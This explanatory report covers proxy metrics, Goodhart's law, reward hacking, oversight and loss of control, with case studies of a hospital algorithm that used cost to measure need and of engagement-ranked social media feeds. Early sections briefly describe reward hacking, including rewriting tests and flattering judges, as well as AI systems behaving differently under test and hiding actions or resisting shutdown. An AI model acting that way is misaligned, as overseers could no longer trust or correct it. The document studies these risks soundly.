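# Oversight of AI systems that optimise proxy metrics, and the risk of losing control of them

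## Proxy metrics, oversight and loss of control: the basic ideas

Most AI systems work by raising or predicting a number. A recommendation system ranks posts by the clicks it predicts for them, and training makes a language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The number is a proxy metric. It stands in for the intended goal, which is something people want but cannot easily measure, such as satisfaction or a correct and useful answer. The proxy is chosen because the two usually rise and fall together. When they stop doing so, it matters whether people notice and can correct the system and, in the most extreme scenarios, whether they can still stop it.

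### Why designers use proxies

Proxies are much older than computers. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. A proxy can go wrong by leaving out part of the goal, as a step count leaves out sleep. It can also include everything that matters but weight it badly, or measure something else that merely tends to accompany the goal. Neth grants that proxies make decisions possible when the true value is too complicated to measure.

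*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. There is also no formula for truthfulness, so developers of language models build a substitute for what they want to measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. An automatic check is harder to sway with an appealing answer than a human judge is, but it is narrow, because it typically rewards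 the right final answer however the model arrived at it.

Optimising a proxy means searching for options that score well on it. The intensity of that search is called optimisation pressure, and it can range from picking the best of ten drafts to months of training. People optimise metrics too. Programmers whose employers count lines of code write long, repetitive code. But a programmer first has to work out how the measure works and then decide to exploit it, and many never bother. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI removes this step, because a model's behaviour adapts to the score during training without anyone having to understand the test.

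### Goodhart's law

The tendency of a proxy metric to become less reliable once it is used as a target is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". For example, a central bank that sees one quantity reliably track another, and starts steering by it, may find that the relationship no longer holds. The best-known version of the law is broader and comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

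The popular version of Goodhart's law covers so much that it explains little. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge.

The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. For example, the student with the top mark in an exam is probably both able and lucky, and will probably do a little worse next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

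In the extremal variant, the search reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that works well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings stop tracking wind damage in the most destructive storms.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on a correlation and the action changes it. For example, a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to find the windiest valley and fills it with windmills may slow the wind enough to make the map wrong.

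In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own aims. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras.

The regressional variant lends itself to arithmetic. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as

M = G + noise,

where M is the proxy and G the true value. Suppose that the true value and the error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone scores 1,000 options and takes the top one. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 above the mean. The proxy is the sum of two such quantities, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winner scores about

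3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6.

Value and error have the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winning option's score consists of about 2.3 of true value and about 2.3 of error.

Anyone who took the score at face value gets half of what they expected. They still chose well, though. An option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and even a perfect measure would have found one worth only 3.24. Searching harder keeps paying, too:

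| Options searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Searching more options widens the gap between the top-scoring option's score and its true value, but it also raises that true value. The same pattern holds for a worse proxy, though the amounts differ. If the variance of the error triples, the top-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 6.5 and is worth about 1.6. Its score is higher and its true value lower than before, but it is still worth more than a random pick.

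Goodhart's law in its mildest form is a reason to discount scores, but not to stop optimising. The arithmetic depends on extreme errors being rare, as they are in a bell curve. Where they are much more common, heavy optimisation can gain nothing or even do harm. The arithmetic also assumes a fixed list of options, whereas training a model produces new ones. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation moves a language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, which the bell-curve example does not cover.

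### Misspecification, misgeneralisation and reward hacking

Misspecification is a gap between the goal designers intend for an AI system and the objective they give it, and it can lead the system to pursue the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, describes a study in which people under time pressure rated a system's summaries of texts. The ratings were meant to be a proxy for accuracy. Training the system on them made its summaries more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

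A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its objective is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. In misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

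The failure is less visible than the usual retelling suggests, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained the same way still got the coin in 59% of the test levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at dodging monsters and lava. A tester who saw the success rate without a baseline could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin but was not very good at the game.

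*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systems that competently pursue the wrong goal from systems that simply break down. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and earned little reward or penalty. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties. An agent that competently does the wrong thing can therefore do more damage than a broken one. Something similar happened with Gopher, a large language model. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model was to request the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6. A system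 doesn't need to want anything to have a goal in the paper's sense; its behaviour in a given setting only has to amount to performing a task well.

The distinction matters to designers because it affects which fix will work. A better metric can fix misspecification, but the coin agent already had a perfect metric and needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

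It is unclear how much misgeneralisation matters in today's general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence in 2025 that it was a major cause of their misbehaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for both misgeneralisation and reward hacking "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

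Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or evaluation objective by a shortcut that does not achieve the intended goal. Two stock examples appear in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026): a cleaning robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess and closes its cameras, and an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race. Wang and colleagues give a more exact version. Let r* be the true objective and r̃ the proxy reward. The proxy gap for an input x and an output y is

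Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

and reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that maximise r̃ while making r* worse. By that stricter standard the best-of-1,000 example involves no hacking, because the true value rises along with the score.

The shortcuts range from crude to elaborate. A model may pad its answers, flatter its judges, fabricate the reasoning behind a guess, exploit a blind spot in the program that grades it, or rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues consider misgeneralisation closely related, and some writers use the terms almost interchangeably. The distinction is still useful, because an agent can misgeneralise without exploiting a loophole in its score. The coin agent did so, since it scored nothing whenever it missed the coin.

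### Oversight

A flawed metric does limited damage if people catch the problem and fix it. Oversight is meant to do this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. Oversight requires people to be able to see what the system does, judge whether that is acceptable, correct it where it is not, and stop it if correction fails.

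Different people may hold these abilities and use them at different speeds. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, a system designer reviews results over many patients and retrains the model when its accuracy drifts, and a compliance officer can order retraining in response to reports from patients. Each of them needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough power to act on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that people who routinely approve every output are part of the process but do not oversee it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

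Proxy metrics make AI systems harder to judge because an overseer who watches only the number that a system optimises will see it rise whether or not the system is achieving the intended goal. To detect the difference, the overseer needs other evidence about the goal, but any such evidence can also become a target once people act on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers had deliberately written software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance while it was running. An AI model can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

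Speed also makes it harder to oversee agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A person can check a diagnosis before anyone acts on it, but an agent acts as it works. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening on an agent's actions, whether live or afterwards, has structural limits. One alternative is to set boundaries before deployment, so that the agent is unable to take some of the actions a person would otherwise have to correct or stop.

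### Loss of control

Loss of control is the extreme case, in which oversight has failed and people cannot restore it. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off has caused an incident, perhaps a serious one, but does not meet this definition because the engineer could readily regain control.

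Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk and colleagues go further and include any failure in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the existing definitions, found no usable consensus, and proposed a scale instead. A scale is attractive because some definitions, taken literally, would include a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) shows. The Playbook's scale runs from deviations, which cause limited harm, through bounded loss of control, where the damage is severe but people can still contain it, to strict loss of control,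 which is permanent. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with the upper end of this scale. Before comparing two claims about loss of control, it helps to check that they concern the same part of the scale.

Loss of control could be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone might build or instruct a system to do this, but most research concerns systems that would do it without anyone intending it. In the passive form, people hand over decisions to AI systems and gradually stop directing what the systems do, even though the systems don't resist control. This could happen because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because people have come to trust the system, or because a competitor has already delegated more. The 2025 edition of the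 report links the passive form to automation bias, the well-documented habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without much scrutiny, and notes that researchers have studied this form particularly little. Experts disagree widely about how likely either form is.

A bad metric is therefore different from a loss of control, and any claim that one leads to the other needs an argument. Uuk and colleagues make a similar distinction for alignment, meaning that a system robustly pursues what its developers intend. Alignment would be enough to keep a system controllable, but it is not necessary, since good safeguards may contain a system with the wrong goal. A feed that promotes the wrong posts is still under control if its owners can see the problem and change the ranking. Passive loss of control is harder to judge this way, because owners may keep the power to change a system long after they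 have lost the habit of using it, or the incentive to.

Four practical questions follow. How seriously do experts take the risk that AI systems escape human control? How can designers choose better metrics? Should a system found to be faulty keep running while people correct it? What does the law require of those responsible?

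## A hospital programme that used cost to measure need

One of the best-documented cases of a badly chosen metric comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. Many ran care-management programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places were expensive, so hospitals and insurers used commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

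Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these products at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records, which is more than outsiders can usually get for a commercial algorithm. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

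### How the algorithm chose patients

The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, along with facts such as age and sex. It did not use race. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the current year, and that prediction served as the risk score. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. For anyone above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolment.

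The programme was meant to reach the people with the greatest need for care, and it used cost as the proxy metric. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers already record what that care costs, and the programme existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

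The algorithm met that standard. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same: $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health. Their diabetes was more severe, and earlier research suggests that a difference of that size is associated with a 30% difference in mortality.

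The researchers' test for bias can be written in one line. If R is the risk score and Y is some outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to Y when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. The equation roughly held when Y was cost and failed when Y was health.

### Why an accurate prediction understated need

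Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible causes: trouble getting to appointments or leaving work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. They could not tell from their own data how much each contributed.

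Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly while the other cannot get time off work and misses appointments. The second patient's claims show less care and smaller bills. An algorithm trained on many such records correctly learns that people with this kind of history usually cost less the following year too, so it gives the second patient a lower score, although the two are equally ill. The second patient would have to be sicker to get the same score, and Black patients were more often in this position.

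Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the difference was in the spending that the algorithm predicted. With more data or a better model, it would only have predicted the same spending more accurately. Cost understated the needs of Black patients before anyone trained an algorithm on it, so this was misspecification rather than a case of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation spoils a measure that was once sound.

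Counting how many patients of each race were selected would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so they might have seemed to be favoured. But Black patients were much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and on that basis their share should have been higher still.

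The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how much higher the Black share of selected patients would be if Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. They repeatedly compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

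That figure measures the gap in health and is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The swaps relied on illnesses that an algorithm in use would have had to predict. They only replaced White patients with Black ones, whereas a new ranking by health would also admit sick White patients from below the cutoff. None of the algorithms the researchers later trained came near 46.5%.

### Changing the predicted quantity

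An algorithm's label is the quantity it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data by the same method, again without race, and varied only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each algorithm on two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest.

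The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%. The middle columns show these patients' share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions in the test group.

| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
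| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice between the three labels nearly doubles the share of Black patients among the patients selected, although all three look defensible on predictive performance alone. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions means that the selected patients account for 12.1% of total cost instead of 16.5%, but their share of avoidable cost hardly changes. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so the switch would have reduced a hospital's potential savings very little.

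After finishing this analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer. The developer repeated it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

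That is a large improvement from changing only the label, but it was a result on past data. Nobody had yet shown that more of the right patients got places in the programme, or that anyone's health improved. The way the teams measured bias also made the repair look somewhat better than it was. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the health part of the index was a prediction of active chronic conditions, which the teams also counted to measure the bias.

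### What happened during the repair

Obermeyer and colleagues do not mention any suspension of the algorithm while this work went on. They hoped to introduce the improvements in a later round of development, but regulators wanted faster action. On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, which the study had not named. In the letter, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the departments identified it as Impact Pro and told the company either to show that it did not discriminate or "to cease using" it.

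More than four years later, Obermeyer told the US Senate that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied "remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). The testimony concerns a family of algorithms and does not mention Impact Pro, so it does not show whether that product ever changed.

The software did not contribute to the delay, because it could not resist correction. It produced scores, took no actions of its own, and could not influence whether people retrained it or switched it off. Oversight failed earlier, because nobody had noticed that anything needed correcting. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer recalls that the algorithm came to affect tens of millions of people a year and "no one caught it", not the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors or the patients.

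Doctors were supposed to act as a human check, and they could see patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone. Still, a doctor who considers one patient at a time would struggle to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands.

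### A procedure for choosing a target

People could use a method drawn from this case without understanding the inside of a model. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, recommends first asking, before anyone touches the data, what information an ideal algorithm would provide. Applied to the hospital, the procedure is as follows.

1. Name the decision. Here it is who gets a place in the care-management programme.
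2. Name the quantity that would best guide the decision if someone could know it. Ideally this is how much each patient would benefit. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so future health needs took its place.
3. Compare the proxy with the best available evidence of that quantity, group by group. Do Black and White patients with the same score have the same burden of illness? Answering this takes data on race, even if the algorithm uses none.
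4. If the groups differ, change the predicted quantity and leave the rest of the system alone.
5. Test again on patients outside the training data, and check what the new label does to other aims, such as saving money.

Ordinary validation leaves out the third step. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have cleared the hospital's algorithm, since cost is reliable and well measured. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) makes it a standard part of an audit to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

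Such an audit can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same three labels and identified the least biased one using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A developer could therefore compare candidate labels before training a full system.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published in 2024, returned to the care-management case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. An input can improve predictions of a proxy without improving predictions of the goal. For example, distance from a clinic might help predict spending but have little to do with how ill someone is.

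The procedure finds a better measure of need, but it is still a proxy. A chronic condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a count of conditions can understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Cost has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. A simple count also treats mild and severe cases of a disease alike.

The ideal quantity may not be in the data. As Obermeyer told the Senate, health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs". The benefit of a place in the programme is even harder to record, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Comparing labels against several imperfect measures, as the researchers did with diagnoses and laboratory results, reduces the risk of being misled by any one of them.

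### US health rules up to 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its rules under that section to bar discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these tools range from software to paper flowcharts, and their uses include deciding who is eligible for certain care. The hospital's algorithm fits that description well.

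Healthcare organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, including by making reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that enforcement had become less certain by then, after HHS reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website. A federal court later struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions, but HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability.

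Disclosure rules, by contrast, have loosened. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended use, its training data, its known risks and how its developer had validated it. On 26 October 2026 ONC, the office in charge of health technology, finalised HTI-5, a rule that removes the requirement to provide these facts, known as "model cards". The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy when it proposed the change. Most provisions take effect 60 days after publication, in late December 2026, according to the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

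A model card alone would probably not have exposed the hospital's problem. The algorithm predicted cost well, so an accurate card would have shown good performance. The card would have helped only a reader who noticed that the label was cost and asked how cost compared with need in different groups.

Obermeyer's proposal to the Senate addresses that question. Public health programmes would pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated clearly what it predicts, and a developer could not market a prediction of cost as a measure of "health needs". Evaluators would then test the algorithm's accuracy on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. They would need only its outputs, so developers could keep the workings of their models secret. Obermeyer has an interest in the proposal because he co-founded a company that runs such evaluations, though it offers them free of charge.

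## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike the hospital's algorithm, which predicted a single quantity, a social media feed combines predictions of many, mostly forms of engagement such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement is easy to record and is clearly related to what people enjoy. But people also stop for things that upset them, and they comment on posts they think are wrong. Authors can see which of their posts spread and write more of that kind, so Goodhart's law matters here in a way that it did not in the hospital.

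### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app, its software first gathers candidate posts. Twitter, now called X, explained in 2023 that it narrowed hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 at this stage. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this particular user is to click on each post, comment on it or share it, and how long they will look at it. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. For a user u and a post p,

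score(u, p) = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · E(viewing time),

where P is a predicted probability, E is a predicted average, and the company chooses the weights w₁ to w₄. Real systems have more terms, and engineers add rules on top, for example to stop one account from filling the screen. An internal TikTok document that Ben Smith described in the New York Times in 2021, in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, contains a formula of the same shape, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all.

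Suppose a feed ranks two posts using only likes and comments, with a weight of 1 on likes. One post is a friend's holiday photo, which the user will probably like but not discuss. The other is a complaint about parking that tends to start arguments.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment weighs 5 | Score if a comment weighs 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
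| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The photo ranks first when comments have a weight of 5, and the complaint ranks first when the weight is 30. The order flips when the weight passes 12.5. The user and the posts are the same in both cases, and all four predictions may be perfectly accurate. As in the hospital, checking their accuracy would not reveal a problem.

In 2023, Twitter's published code gave a weight of 0.5 to a predicted like, 1 to a repost, 13.5 to a reply, and 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A predicted mute or block of the author, or a request to see less of them, had a weight of −74, and a predicted report of the post had a weight of −369. These weights exaggerate how much Twitter valued replies, because its engineers had originally set them so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score, and a rare action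 needs a large weight to do that.

The engineers later adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's overall metrics. Companies usually test new weights on a random group of users and keep the change if those users come back more often or stay longer. Optimisation therefore happens in two places, as the software searches for the posts that score best under the current weights and the company searches for the weights that do best on its own measures of success.

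The purpose of a feed is also less clear than that of the hospital programme. Users may want to be entertained, informed or in touch with friends, while the company sells advertising and wants them to return. If the company's real aim is time spent, a feed that maximises it has the right objective from the company's point of view, however users feel about it afterwards. Changing the hospital's label sacrificed very little in potential savings, whereas a better feed might cost its owner money.

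### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook publicly changed its metric in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its product teams would now aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions" rather than find relevant content. He reasoned that talking with friends and family is better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

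The company also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz reported it in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, which drew on documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. Facebook needed a number to stand for meaningful interaction, and settled on a points system:

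| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The system captures part of the intended goal, since a conversation between friends scores well. But a long quarrel under a post also earns points for every significant comment, and the score doesn't show which of the two took place.

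Facebook's own researchers soon wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, and that the company's approach was having unhealthy effects, particularly on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The parties had learned what the metric rewarded and produced more of it, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

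The parties' accounts are testimony, and politicians may find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning. Facebook replied publicly in 2021 that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the internal criticism was narrower. It held that this ranking gave divisive posts more reach than they would otherwise have had, and the effects of Facebook's later changes to the weights support it.

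*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) describes the clearest example, Facebook's weighting of the angry reaction. From 2017, Facebook counted any emoji reaction, including the angry face, as much as five likes. It lowered the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight to zero and raised the "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, without the drop in activity that the company had feared.

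Facebook made other changes more reluctantly. Its ranking had also rewarded posts that its model predicted people would reshare in long chains. In the spring of 2020 the company stopped using that prediction to rank posts about civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, meaning the points. Facebook had adopted the points as a proxy for something else, but it now treated a fall in them as a reason against a change meant to improve what people saw.

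In 2021 Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Its parent company, Meta, partly reversed this policy in January 2025. It began treating political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, using both likes and viewing behaviour to rank them.

Facebook kept the feed running while researchers studied its effects. It had little technical reason to suspend it, since engineers can test a new weight on a small share of users and restore the old one within hours. Deciding what to change took much longer. More than a year could pass between a finding and a change to the weights, and people kept seeing the posts in question during that time.

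### Experiments with other ways of ranking

If engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, researchers can ask them instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 users in the United States and used their browsers to collect about ten posts from the top of each person's personalised feed and the ten or so most recent posts from accounts the person followed. For every post in both sets, participants said whether they wanted to see posts like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

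Of the political posts that Twitter's algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological set. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political posts less than the chronological ones, so at least in politics, engagement ranking was not simply giving people what they said they wanted.

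The researchers then re-sorted the same posts by each participant's answers. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility. They also contained fewer posts from the participant's political opponents, which accounted for some of the improvement. Nobody used these feeds, so the researchers could show what a feed based on stated preferences would contain, but not whether people would be more satisfied with it, or still using it, after a month.

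Field experiments are better suited to that sort of question because they change what people see in daily use. The best known from before 2025 is Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, run with Meta's cooperation. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Removing engagement ranking does not by itself produce a good feed, since the newest posts are not necessarily the best.

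Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed before it appeared, so the researchers did not need X's permission. A language model scored each political post for hostility to the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved high-scoring posts either down or up. After ten days, participants who had seen fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about two points colder. The researchers estimated that a two-point shift was comparable to about three years of change in the US population. It is unknown whether the effect would last, or grow with longer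 exposure.

When a company switches off a ranking algorithm, the effects on users may persist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards more conservative views on several questions, such as which policies should take priority. People who moved the other way did not shift back. The likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the change.

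Two experiments also suggest that less toxic feeds can reduce engagement. Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, some of whom received posts in random order instead of the personalised ranking. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mostly because users with a taste for such posts spent less time on the app. Survey answers suggest that these users went elsewhere. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts also became less toxic.

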